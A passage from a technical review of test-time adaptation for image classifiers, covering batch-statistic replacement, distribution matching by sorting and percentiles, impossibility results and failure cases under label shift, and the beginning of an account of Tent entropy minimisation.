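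This matters for their results on natural shifts. On ImageNet-V2, batch statistics lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. ECE improved from 0.085 to 0.065, but the Brier score, which can't improve in that way, got slightly worse. On ImageNet-A, a different network's ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.29, while its accuracy only went from 1.80% to 1.87%. The network was less overconfident but still wrong about 98% of the time. Batch statistics do improve calibration on synthetic corruptions, but a lower ECE shouldn't count as a success when accuracy has dropped or barely changed.

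### Newer ways of estimating the statistics

Recent work mostly accepts that test statistics are useful and looks for better ways to estimate them. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes a test of whether they help when one copy of the network (the teacher) guides the training of another. Adjusting the teacher's BN statistics to the test data gave better overall results than keeping the source statistics.

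This approach still has a weakness with small batches. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several batch sizes on images of cells. With small batches, the methods that relied on test statistics performed worse, and their results varied a lot from run to run.

One remedy is a running average over the stream. After each batch, the new estimate could be, for example, 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's value. If the average starts from the source statistics, they still have a weight of 35% after ten batches and almost none after fifty. Schneider and colleagues found that a running average comes close to using the whole test set even when the images arrive one at a time. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes MixNorm, a 2021 method that predicts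 statistics for each image and then refines them with a running average of earlier images. A running average keeps using old images after they stop being relevant, so it lags behind when the weather changes.

Researchers have not settled how much weight the source statistics should keep. *SPeaR* (2026) describes a method that mixes source and test statistics in fixed proportions. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, an equal mix was the best of five settings for batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images. With a fixed $N$, the weight on the test images would instead grow with batch size. For $N=16$, it would be 20% in a batch of 4 and 94% in a batch of 256. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 results partly agree with *SPeaR*. The best weight on the test images was about 6% with one image and 20% with eight, but it stayed at about a third from 16 to 64 images. Both findings suggest that, at least on these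 benchmarks, the source statistics do more than compensate for a shortage of test images.

*Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) changes the weight over time instead. Its rule, ProgBN, treats the source statistics as a prior worth a fixed number of units and weighs them against the square root of the number of images so far. The weight on the target therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly. This looks like Schneider and colleagues' rule, but less sampling noise can't be the reason to trust the target statistics more over time, because ProgBN computes them from the current image alone and the estimate for the five-hundredth image is no more precise than the one for the first.

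None of these rules solves the problem of mixed batches, because even an accurate estimate still averages across the corruptions. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), larger batches raised the accuracy of Tent with a ResNet-50 on a mixture of all 15 corruptions, but accuracy remained below the average from adapting to each corruption separately. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) splits each batch into groups of images with similar features and computes a mean and variance for each group. The groups are smaller than the batch and may contain only a few classes, so the method mixes each group's statistics with the stored source values, much as Schneider and colleagues do for a small batch.

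## Correcting the whole distribution of activations

Two sets of activations can have the same mean and variance but quite different distributions. Suppose a channel's source activations are 0, 1 and 2, and a corruption squares them to give 0, 1 and 4. Shifting and rescaling the new values to the old mean of 1 and variance of 2/3 produces 0.20, 0.68 and 2.12. The middle value, which used to equal the mean, is now well below it, and no other shift and scale would restore all three values. Sorting both sets and replacing each corrupted value with the source value of the same rank restores 0, 1 and 2 exactly.

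A mean and a variance completely determine a normal distribution, but activations often aren't normal. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) reports that the features in its networks were heavily skewed and had two peaks. *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf, 2021) therefore corrects the shape of the distribution by sorting, one image at a time, without changing any weights.

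### Sorting the activations of one image

The method needs some preparation with the training set. Each training image goes through the finished network, and at each layer the method pools the activations of all channels and positions into one list, subtracts the list's mean and sorts it. It then averages the smallest values of all the images, then the second smallest, and so on. With $M$ training images, the $i$-th target value is

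$$t_{(i)}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a'^{(m)}_{(i)},$$

where $a'$ is a centred activation and the bracketed subscript gives its rank. If there were only two training images, with centred lists −2, 0, 2 and 0, 0, 0, the targets would be −1, 0 and 1.

This average list is the one-dimensional *Wasserstein barycentre* of the training images' distributions, meaning the distribution with the smallest total squared Wasserstein distance to them. Barycentres usually take a lot of computation, but in one dimension the distance between two equally long lists depends only on the gaps between values of the same rank, so sorting and averaging are enough.

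When a test image arrives, the method pools, centres and sorts its activations in the same way. Each activation $a_j$, with rank $i$ in the list, then gets the correction

$$\Delta_j=\begin{cases}t_{(i)}-a'_{(i)} & \text{if } a_j\neq 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } a_j=0.\end{cases}$$

The exception for zeros matters because the correction comes after the ReLU, a function that sets all negative values to zero. Many activations are zero at that point, and accuracy drops if the correction makes them nonzero.

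Take a layer with the activations 5, 1 and 3, and the targets −1, 0 and 1. The mean is 3, so the centred values are 2, −2 and 0, or −2, 0 and 2 when sorted. The lowest has to rise by 1, the middle one is already right, and the highest has to fall by 1. Adding these corrections to the original activations turns 5, 1, 3 into 4, 2, 3. The mean is still 3, so this step changes the spread and shape of the distribution but not its location. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix differs from this formula. It starts from the centred activations and never adds the mean back, so it would give 1, −1, 0.)

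A second step pulls each activation part of the way back towards its original value. Fuchs and colleagues borrow this from image denoising, where a prior term favours what clean data look like and a likelihood term favours what the sensor recorded. Without the second term, a perfect match to the training distribution could destroy the spatial pattern in the activations. The two steps have sizes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and after one round the activation is

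$$\tilde a_j=a_j+\lambda_1(1-\lambda_2)\,\Delta_j.$$

On CIFAR-10-C the sizes were 1.0 and 0.2, which would turn 5, 1, 3 into 4.2, 1.8, 3. On ImageNet-C both were 0.5, so each non-zero activation moved a quarter of the way to its target. The method corrects the layers in order, passing each layer's corrected activations to the next.

The correction pools all the channels, although BN treats each one separately, because a single channel's distribution depends heavily on what is in the picture. One image therefore can't be expected to match an average over thousands of others. When Fuchs and colleagues compared a test image with the one least like it, the individual channels were very different, but the distribution over the whole layer had much the same shape.

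The drawback is that the method cannot identify which channel has shifted. If a corruption raised one channel from 0 to 4 and lowered another from 4 to 0, the sorted list would not change and the correction would do nothing.

### What the correction gains

Fuchs and colleagues tested networks with BN, GroupNorm and filter response normalisation (FRN), which, like GroupNorm, computes its statistics from each image separately. They trained ten ResNet-20 networks of each kind on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on CIFAR-10, but only one ResNet-50 of each kind on ImageNet. These are the average accuracies on corrupted images:

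| Benchmark | BN | BN, corrected | FRN | FRN, corrected | GroupNorm | GroupNorm, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted MNIST | 76.83% | 81.39% | 93.25% | 94.34% | 92.65% | 92.74% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.95% | 76.33% | 75.31% | 75.21% | 77.88% | 77.75% |
| ImageNet-C | 44.24% | 45.15% | 43.72% | 44.80% | 47.27% | 48.20% |

The MNIST result for BN is less solid than it looks. The standard deviation over the ten corrected networks was 5.02 points, compared with 0.80 before correction. On images with altered brightness, average accuracy rose from 26.09% to 62.59% with a standard deviation of 27.52, so the correction must have worked very well for some networks and poorly for others. Accuracy fell on ten of the 15 corruptions, and large gains on brightness, fog and impulse noise account for most of the improvement. The step sizes were also different for each kind of network, and the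 paper compares step sizes by their accuracy on corrupted MNIST itself, so part of the gain may come from tuning on the test data. (The published MNIST averages count the clean images twice. Over the 15 corruptions alone, BN goes from 73.80% to 79.01%.)

The paper also reports an MNIST improvement of 17.51 points, but this compares corrected FRN networks with uncorrected BN ones. Replacing BN with FRN accounts for 16.42 of those points, and the correction adds 1.09.

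On CIFAR-10-C, the BN networks gained the most accuracy on Gaussian blur (69.82% to 78.98%) and contrast (73.85% to 82.95%), but lost accuracy on JPEG compression (77.79% to 74.41%). Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 91.67% to 90.46%. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to the pooled target, which distorts individual channels when there is little else to correct. For FRN and GroupNorm, small losses under mild corruption cancelled the gains under severe corruption. An uncorrected GroupNorm network still beat a corrected BN network on all three benchmarks, so anyone able to retrain would have gained more by switching from BN to GroupNorm.

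Sorting is slow because sorting $N$ values takes time proportional to $N\log N$, and the first BN layer of a ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 activations per image. The average time per ImageNet image rose from 0.1 to 12 milliseconds on four graphics processors.

Unlike replacing the stored normalisation statistics, this method requires running the training images through the network and storing the sorted targets, but it does not need a test batch. The prediction for a foggy image therefore does not depend on whether the other images in the test stream are foggy, noisy or clean.

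Schneider and colleagues lowered the mCE of their ResNet-50 by more than 14 points with full test sets and by more than five with a single test image. Fuchs and colleagues' correction by sorting lowered the mCE of their own ResNet-50 by about one point, from 70.95 to 69.93. The two scores shouldn't be ranked together, because the groups used separately trained models, Fuchs and colleagues averaged over 19 corruptions instead of 15, and neither group tested the other's method. Still, a difference this large makes it unlikely that pooled sorting is the stronger method.

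### Matching the percentiles of each channel

*Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) provides a fair test of whether the shape of the distribution matters, because it uses the same network for both corrections. Its method, AQR, also leaves the weights unchanged, but it treats each channel separately and estimates the test distribution from a batch.

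Before deployment, AQR runs 10,000 training images through the network and stores 101 percentiles for each channel, from the minimum $p_0^S$ to the maximum $p_{100}^S$. It measures them after the normalisation layer and before the activation function. At test time it computes the same percentiles $p_j^T$ on the current batch. An activation $x$ between two neighbouring test percentiles moves to the corresponding place between the two source percentiles:

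$$\mathrm{AQR}(x)=p_j^S+\frac{x-p_j^T}{p_{j+1}^T-p_j^T}\,\big(p_{j+1}^S-p_j^S\big)\qquad\text{for } p_j^T\le x<p_{j+1}^T.$$

For example, suppose the 50th and 51st percentiles are 1.0 and 1.4 in the test batch and 0 and 0.1 in the source. An activation of 1.1 is a quarter of the way from 1.0 to 1.4, so it becomes 0.025, which is a quarter of the way from 0 to 0.1.

Mehrbod and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, exact percentiles recover the source activations perfectly if the corruption applies a strictly increasing function to each unit. The squaring example at the start of this section meets that condition. Matching means and variances recovers them only if the function is a straight line. The proof is useful as an explanation, but random noise doesn't satisfy its assumption. Noise can push apart two activations that were equal on clean images, which no strictly increasing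 function can do, and a percentile map can't make them equal again.

The largest activation in a batch of 128 images is usually smaller than the largest among 10,000 images, so stretching the first to match the second produces values that are too extreme. AQR therefore draws 100 values at random from the source activations, records the smallest and largest, repeats this 1,000 times and stores the average of each. On ImageNet-C this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.9 points with batches of 128 and by 0.9 points with batches of 512. Clipping activations beyond the 1st and 99th percentiles reduced accuracy to 3.4%, even though it affects only about 2% of them. The largest activations evidently carry much of the information the later layers use.

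These are the accuracies of the BN networks at severity 3, averaged over 19 corruptions:

| Benchmark | Unadapted | Batch statistics, 128 images | Percentiles, 128 images | Batch statistics, 512 images | Percentiles, 512 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 55.4% | 75.2% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 47.2% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 41.6% | 52.7% | 53.9% | 53.1% | 54.4% |

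Correcting the mean and variance provides nearly all of the improvement. On ImageNet-C with batches of 128, it adds 11.1 points, and correcting the rest of the distribution adds another 1.2, as it also does at severity 5. On CIFAR-100-C, percentiles do worse with the smaller batches, probably because 101 numbers per channel are harder to estimate than two. Accuracy also falls on some corruptions. On ImageNet-C images with defocus blur, the unadapted ResNet-50 is right on 38.0%, compared with 37.2% using batch statistics and 35.1% using percentiles.

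AQR has a clearer advantage on networks without BN, which have no stored statistics to replace. With batches of 128, it raised the accuracy of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) from 60.0% to 63.7% on ImageNet-C at severity 3, but this required applying the correction only in the upper half of the network. Applying it in all the layers lowered accuracy to about 36%. Mehrbod and colleagues suspect that the correction misses the transformer's residual stream, the running sum that carries information past each block. The right layers to correct therefore depend on the network, and a user with only unlabelled images cannot check them directly.

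### Training the network to match

Other methods change the weights until the target activations match the source distribution. In feature restoration, Eastwood and colleagues store a histogram of the source activations for each feature and class score. They then train the layers before the final classifier until the target histograms match the stored ones. The histogram bins have soft edges, so the counts change smoothly with the activations, which lets gradient descent work. A variant, BUFR, trains the earliest layers first and gradually adds later ones, on the theory that a change of camera or lighting mostly affects early processing.

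They compared several ways of matching on EMNIST-DA, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes with altered appearance. The unadapted network classified 29.5% correctly. Training it to match means and variances gave 51.8%, matching the full covariance matrix gave 67.9%, and matching histograms gave 74.4%. BUFR reached 86.1%, close to the 86.8% from training with target labels. Shape seems to matter much more here than in AQR's results, though the histogram method also matches the class scores, so shape may not explain the whole difference. Relations between features clearly matter too, since matching their covariances added 16 points without using anything beyond second moments. On the mildest shift, matching means and variances was almost as good as matching histograms (85.8% against 86.4%).

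More detail about the distribution doesn't always help. *ActMAD*, by Mirza, Jané Soneira and colleagues (2022), also trains the whole network, but it matches only the mean and variance of each activation, separately at every position in the image. When the researchers matched higher moments as well, error on CIFAR-10-C barely changed (10.5% against 10.4%), but average precision fell from 47.7% to 41.2% in a test on detecting cars, pedestrians and other traffic in simulated fog. They think higher moments are too hard to estimate from the small batches of 30 images used in that test. Ignoring position lowered precision even more, to 38.6%. In a road scene, the sky and the road have different statistics, and a single average per channel mixes them.

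In *Adapting Without Gradients*, Khazem and Mohamed Serouis (2026) use only means and covariances to move one distribution onto another. They estimate a single shift-and-stretch map from the batch and apply it to the stored statistics of every class, without changing the network. On ImageNet-C, where each batch had 64 images for 1,000 classes, applying the map to every batch lowered accuracy by 21.2 points, so their full method returns the unadapted prediction when the map looks unreliable.

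Danda, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, instead match the joint distribution of all the features, including the relations that separate percentiles miss. For a point $z$ and a distribution $F$, they compute

$$U_F(z)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim F}\left[\frac{z-X}{\lVert z-X\rVert}\right],$$

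the average direction from the data towards $z$. On a line this is the share of the data below $z$ minus the share above it, so it is zero at the median. Two distributions with the same $U_F$ everywhere are identical. The method trains a small network to alter each test image before it reaches the frozen classifier, until the values of $U_F$ at the stored source features match. Danda and colleagues note that even a perfect match can leave two classes swapped.

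## When matching activation distributions lowers accuracy

Danda and colleagues' warning about swapped classes applies to every method that matches activation distributions, including AdaBN. The argument for these methods is that a network's later layers classify source activations well, so they should classify target activations equally well if the two distributions match.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because accuracy depends on which activations go with which labels. If $z$ stands for the activations, their overall distribution is a mixture over the classes:

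$$p(z)=\sum_y p(y)\,p(z\mid y).$$

Matching makes this sum the same for source and target, but its terms can still differ. The argument also requires that each activation be as likely to belong to a given class in the target as in the source.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this premise fails completely. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 0 in the left half and class 1 in the right half. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the left half and class 0 in the right half. A classifier that predicts class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5, and class 0 elsewhere, is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly, but the classes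 are in opposite halves. Any classifier of the shifted inputs is right about each point in only one of the two domains, so its source and target error rates add up to 100%. Shifting the means was enough to produce this match, and matching percentiles as well would not reveal the problem.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the target error $\varepsilon_t$ of a classifier $h$ that makes the missing premise explicit:

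$$\varepsilon_t(h)\le \varepsilon_s(h)+d(p_s,p_t)+\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_s|f_s-f_t|,\ \mathbb{E}_t|f_s-f_t|\big\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the source error, $d$ is a distance between the two input distributions, and $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the source and target labelling rules. Matching reduces $d$, but in the example it also makes the last term as large as possible. Measuring that term requires target labels.

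### What the impossibility results require

Perhaps a better algorithm could avoid such failures. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. They considered three assumptions:

- the source and target inputs have similar distributions, as judged by the regions on which the available classifiers can disagree
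- at least one available classifier has low error on both source and target
- the shift is a covariate shift, so the labelling rule stays the same

Earlier work had shown that adaptation succeeds when the source and target distributions are similar and a single classifier works well on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary, even under the assumption of covariate shift.

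Closely spaced points along a line show why covariate shift and similar distributions aren't enough. Suppose the source contains only the odd-numbered points, all in class 0, and the target only the even-numbered ones, all in class 1. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the distributions are similar. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point has two labels. A classifier that learns from the source predicts class 0 along the whole line and gets nearly every target point wrong. If the even-numbered points were in class 0 instead, the algorithm would receive the same data, because it doesn't see target labels. Whatever it predicts, it gets at least half the target points wrong in one of the two cases.

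Importance weighting has the same weakness. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and belong to class 1, except for those between 0.7 and 0.9, which belong to class 0. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The available classifiers predict class 1 below some threshold and class 0 above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7 and predicts class 0 for the whole target. Weighting counts only the source examples above 0.9, so it predicts class 1 for the whole target. If the target inputs are in class 1, weighting is always right and ordinary training always wrong. If they are in class 0, the reverse is true, and the unlabelled data look the same either way. (The second case breaks covariate shift as described, but alternating the source and target points between 0.9 and 1 restores it.)

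These worst-case results show that unlabelled images can't guarantee success, but fog or sensor noise may not behave like alternating points on a line. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which unlabelled target examples provably help. Methods that work on photographs must therefore exploit something about images and networks that these general assumptions leave out.

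The positive result isn't very reassuring either. It bounds target error by the source error, plus a distance between the distributions, plus $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any available classifier achieves on source and target. In the example with swapped halves, matching reduces the distance to zero but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, point out another problem. If the family of networks is flexible enough to make $\lambda$ zero, the distance is at least as large as the gap between target and source error, so the bound is trivially true.

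### Unequal class frequencies

Burns and Steinhardt looked for conditions under which AdaBN fails, starting with label shift. In their example, an input $x$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 2 for class +1 and on −2 for class −1. The classes are equally common in the source, and the classifier, which predicts the sign of $x$, is wrong 2.3% of the time.

In the target data, class −1 makes up 7/8 of the inputs. The distribution within each class is unchanged, so the unadapted classifier still has an error of 2.3%. However, the overall mean has fallen from 0 to −1.5, and restoring it adds 1.5 to every input. The mean of class −1 moves from −2 to −0.5, which puts 31% of that class on the wrong side of zero and raises the total error to 27%. Restoring the variance as well stretches the inputs around zero, which doesn't change any predictions.

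The adjustment also moves the boundary in the wrong direction. When class −1 is this common, a borderline input probably belongs to it, so the best boundary is about 0.49 instead of 0, with an error of 1.4%. Adding 1.5 to every input has the same effect as lowering the boundary to −1.5.

Matching the distributions more completely lowers accuracy further in this example. If all the percentiles match, as in AQR, half of the target inputs end up above zero because half of the source inputs were. The classifier then assigns half of the target inputs to class +1, although only 1/8 belong there, so at least 37.5% of its predictions are wrong.

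Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound for two classes that also covers imperfect matching:

$$\varepsilon_s+\varepsilon_t\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_s(y),p_t(y)\big)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_s(z),p_t(z)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap. The bound applies when the class frequencies differ at least as much as the activations do. It also holds when source and target go through different transformations, as they do when AdaBN gives each its own normalisation statistics. For perfectly matched activations and the class frequencies in the example, the two errors must add up to at least 6.2%, a much weaker bound than the 37.5% from counting predictions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift (2020)* concludes from this bound that better alignment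 means worse joint error when class frequencies differ, although strictly only the lower limit on the error rises.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks to match activations between three digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This is consistent with the theory but not conclusive, because long training can cause such a decline for other reasons.

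Burns and Steinhardt tested AdaBN more directly. They adapted a 37-BN-layer network to CIFAR-10-C images from only some of the ten classes, but still let it predict any of the ten. Accuracy fell as the number of classes decreased, to below 50% with only one class. When they left the last 16 BN layers unadapted, accuracy stayed high even with one class. Leaving the first layers unadapted did not help. They argue that this is because early layers respond to edges and colours, which many classes share, while deep layers respond to features of particular classes. Leaving the last layers unadapted may reduce accuracy on corrupted images only slightly, since Benz and colleagues found that adapting the early layers provides most of the benefit.

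Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, confirmed that layer depth matters. On clean CIFAR-10 images in batches of a single class, their unadapted network was 95.0% accurate, and replacing its source statistics lowered accuracy by 75.1 points. They then kept the source statistics in some randomly chosen channels, increasing the share steadily from none in the first BN layer to all in the last. This reduced the drop to 21.9 points. Choosing the channels by their sensitivity to individual classes reduced it further, to 8.0 points.

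They also found that the most common class in a batch loses the most accuracy, while rare or absent classes lose little and sometimes gain. In the deep layers of a good classifier, each class forms a tight cluster in its own direction. If nearly every image in a batch shows a cat, the batch mean is close to the centre of the cat cluster, so subtracting it removes much of what identifies a cat. The other clusters lie in different directions, so the subtraction hardly moves them towards a decision boundary.

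Label shift also harms methods that do much more than replace statistics. *RLSbench (2023)* tested 13 domain-adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of distributions and found that failures under changed class proportions were more widespread than researchers had known. Balancing the data by predicted class during training and then adjusting the classifier to the estimated target frequencies often recovered 2 to 10 points. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence (2026)* notes that real shifts often combine label shift with covariate shift.

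### Altered image regions

AdaBN can also fail when class frequencies stay the same. BN pools all the positions in a channel, so a change in one part of the image affects how BN normalises the rest.

Burns and Steinhardt represent two regions of an image by one number each, $x_1$ and $x_2$. $x_1$ is centred on 6 for class +1 and on 2 for class −1, and the classifier puts its boundary at 4. $x_2$ is centred on 4 for both classes and doesn't affect the prediction. All have variance 1. If a shift sets $x_2$ to zero in every image, the unadapted classifier's accuracy doesn't change. But the mean over both regions falls from 4 to 2, and AdaBN adds 2 to both numbers to restore it. This moves the centre of class −1 from 2 to 4, which is on the boundary, so half of that class is misclassified and total error rises from 2.3% to 25%.

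(The paper gives the pooled variance as 1 before the shift and 1/2 after it, which omits the spread between classes and between regions. The full values are 3 and 6.5. The error is the same with either pair, because class −1 sits exactly at the new pooled mean and rescaling doesn't move it off the boundary.)

To test this on photographs, Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of every image, leaving only the central quarter of its area. AdaBN lowered accuracy on these images from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Pictures of the activations showed that, as expected, accuracy fell because AdaBN rescaled the values at the centre of the image to compensate for the border, although they had been suitable before adaptation.

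Keeping separate statistics for each position, as ActMAD does, should avoid this mistake, but it requires estimating many more values from the same images.

### Changed proportions within a class

The images of one class often fall into distinct groups, such as buses seen from the front and from the side. If one group becomes more common, the mean and variance of the activations change even though the images within each group look the same as before.

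In Burns and Steinhardt's example, class −1 consists of two equal-sized groups, centred on −9 and −1, each with variance 1, and the classifier again predicts the sign of the input. In the target, three quarters of the class belong to the group at −9. This shift lowers the unadapted classifier's error on the class from 7.9% to 4.0%, because the group at −9 is far from the boundary.

The mean of the class, however, has gone from −5 to −7 and its variance from 17 to 13. Restoring both sends an input $x$ to

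$$\sqrt{17/13}\,(x+7)-5,$$

so the group at −1 moves to about 1.86, across the boundary at 0. The classifier now gets 95% of that group wrong, and the error on the class rises to 24%.

The calculation normalises a single class, so it also shows a problem for methods that match each class separately. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift (2024)* describes such matching as relatively reliable under label shift, which makes sense because class frequencies no longer affect the statistics. But matching each class's mean and variance can fail when the mix of groups within a class changes. A test-time method also has to estimate the classes from the predictions it is meant to improve.

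AdaBN also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, from 94.8% to 92.8%. Burns and Steinhardt used the whole test set, so a shortage of images is unlikely to be the cause. They trace the loss to data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. Their network had trained on randomly shifted crops, with black strips filling the space outside the original picture. The test images had no strips. In one early channel, the strips had produced a spike of activations during training, and without that spike the mean was lower at test time. AdaBN therefore raised all the remaining activations, although they had needed no correction.

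The remedy is to apply the training augmentation to the test images while estimating the statistics, then to predict on the unaltered images. These are the accuracies:

| Test set | Unadapted | AdaBN | AdaBN with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet, clean | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, clean | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
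| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Augmentation removes essentially all the loss on clean images and turns the loss on ImageNet-V2 into a small gain. But it also reduces AdaBN's gain on ImageNet-C from 8.8 points to 5.2, possibly because ImageNet training usually resizes its random crops. Resizing changes the coarseness of noise and blur, so the statistics no longer fit the test images.

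### Which changes the correction repairs

AdaBN reverses a shift exactly if the shift changes every activation $x$ in a channel to $ax+b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every image and position. All the failures above break this condition. Burns and Steinhardt suggest that many corruptions come close to meeting it because of how image networks detect patterns. If every picture turns greener, a channel that detects green responds more strongly everywhere. A green picture may have suggested a frog before the shift, but now it must be unusually green to do so, and subtracting the new mean corrects for this. If blur weakens every edge, an edge detector's outputs shrink towards zero, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation restores their usual range.

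Real corruptions also leave a remainder that doesn't fit $ax+b$. Burns and Steinhardt prove that the correction still brings activations close to their original values if this remainder is small compared with $a$. When a corruption weakens a channel to a fifth of its strength ($a=0.2$), the correction has to multiply both the channel's weakened signal and the remainder by about five.

If this account is right, AdaBN should mainly help with changes in local image statistics, such as texture, colour and sharpness, and do little for changes in viewpoint or choice of objects. Burns and Steinhardt cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, and that aligning BN statistics between two pictures can transfer the style of one to the other. Consistent with this, the table shows that AdaBN improves accuracy on ImageNet-C and on Stylized ImageNet, which changes the texture and style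 of photographs, but lowers it on ImageNet-V2.

The gain on Stylized ImageNet is 43% in relative terms but only 3.1 points, compared with 8.8 points on ImageNet-C. Schneider and colleagues likewise gained much less on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-R mix many styles, so no single $a$ and $b$ suits all their images. A large gain therefore seems to require much the same change in style in every image.

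Later results on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions, follow the same pattern. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*. BATCLIP, which adapts normalisation or encoder parameters, had the highest accuracy on corrupted images (30.9%, against 25.5% without adaptation) but almost no advantage on natural shifts (57.5% against 57.2%). These results support the account only indirectly, because BATCLIP updates parameters by gradient descent instead of replacing stored statistics.

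These findings qualify Schneider and colleagues' advice to adapt whenever inputs may be out of domain. In the table, plain AdaBN lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on clean ImageNet and raises it by 8.8 on ImageNet-C. If every test stream resembled one of these two datasets, always adapting would raise average accuracy as long as more than about 5% of the streams were corrupted. If the uncorrupted streams resembled ImageNet-V2 instead, more than about 21% would have to be corrupted. Always adapting is likely to help for a camera whose main problems are weather and sensor noise, with a steady mix of classes.

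Matching activation distributions is a poor choice when the type of shift is unknown, because a black border or a batch from one class can lower accuracy by far more than 0.5 points. A large change in the normalisation statistics doesn't identify these cases, since fog, borders and a new mix of classes can all produce one. Burns and Steinhardt are concerned about uses such as self-driving cars, where an unforeseen shift may break the method's assumptions without anyone noticing.

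## Minimising prediction entropy at test time: the Tent method

Unlike methods that only match activation distributions, Tent uses the network's predictions to adapt it. It still normalises each batch with the batch's own statistics, but it also trains the affine parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the predictions more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) first described the method in *Fully Test-time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization*, which they later retitled *Tent*, short for test entropy minimisation.

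Tent is motivated by the observation that low-entropy predictions are wrong less often than high-entropy ones on CIFAR-100-C, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. Heavier corruption also tends to raise both a network's entropy and its loss, the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give a rank correlation of 0.61 between entropy and loss across corruption types and severities, where 1 would mean that the two rank the test sets identically and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.

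Researchers had already used entropy minimisation in semi-supervised learning, where they added it to a loss on labelled examples. Tent drops the labelled examples and minimises entropy alone. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes it as a simple baseline that needs little compute and assumes confident predictions on the target data are usually correct.

### What happens to each batch

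The network must have trained on labels for the task, must output probabilities, and must be differentiable. Ordinary image classifiers meet all these conditions. Before the first batch, Tent discards the stored source statistics and freezes every parameter except the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each BN channel. It then handles a batch of $B$ images as follows:

1. The images pass through the network, and each BN layer normalises them with the mean and variance of this batch.
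2. The network outputs its predictions $p_1,\dots,p_B$. In online use these are the final answers for the batch.
3. Tent averages the entropies of the predictions and computes the gradient of that average with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
4. An optimiser takes one small step against the gradient.

If $\eta$ is the step size, the basic update is

$$L=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i),\qquad \gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}.$$

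(A diagram in the published paper prints these updates with a plus sign, which would increase the entropy. Minimisation subtracts the gradient, and so does the code.)

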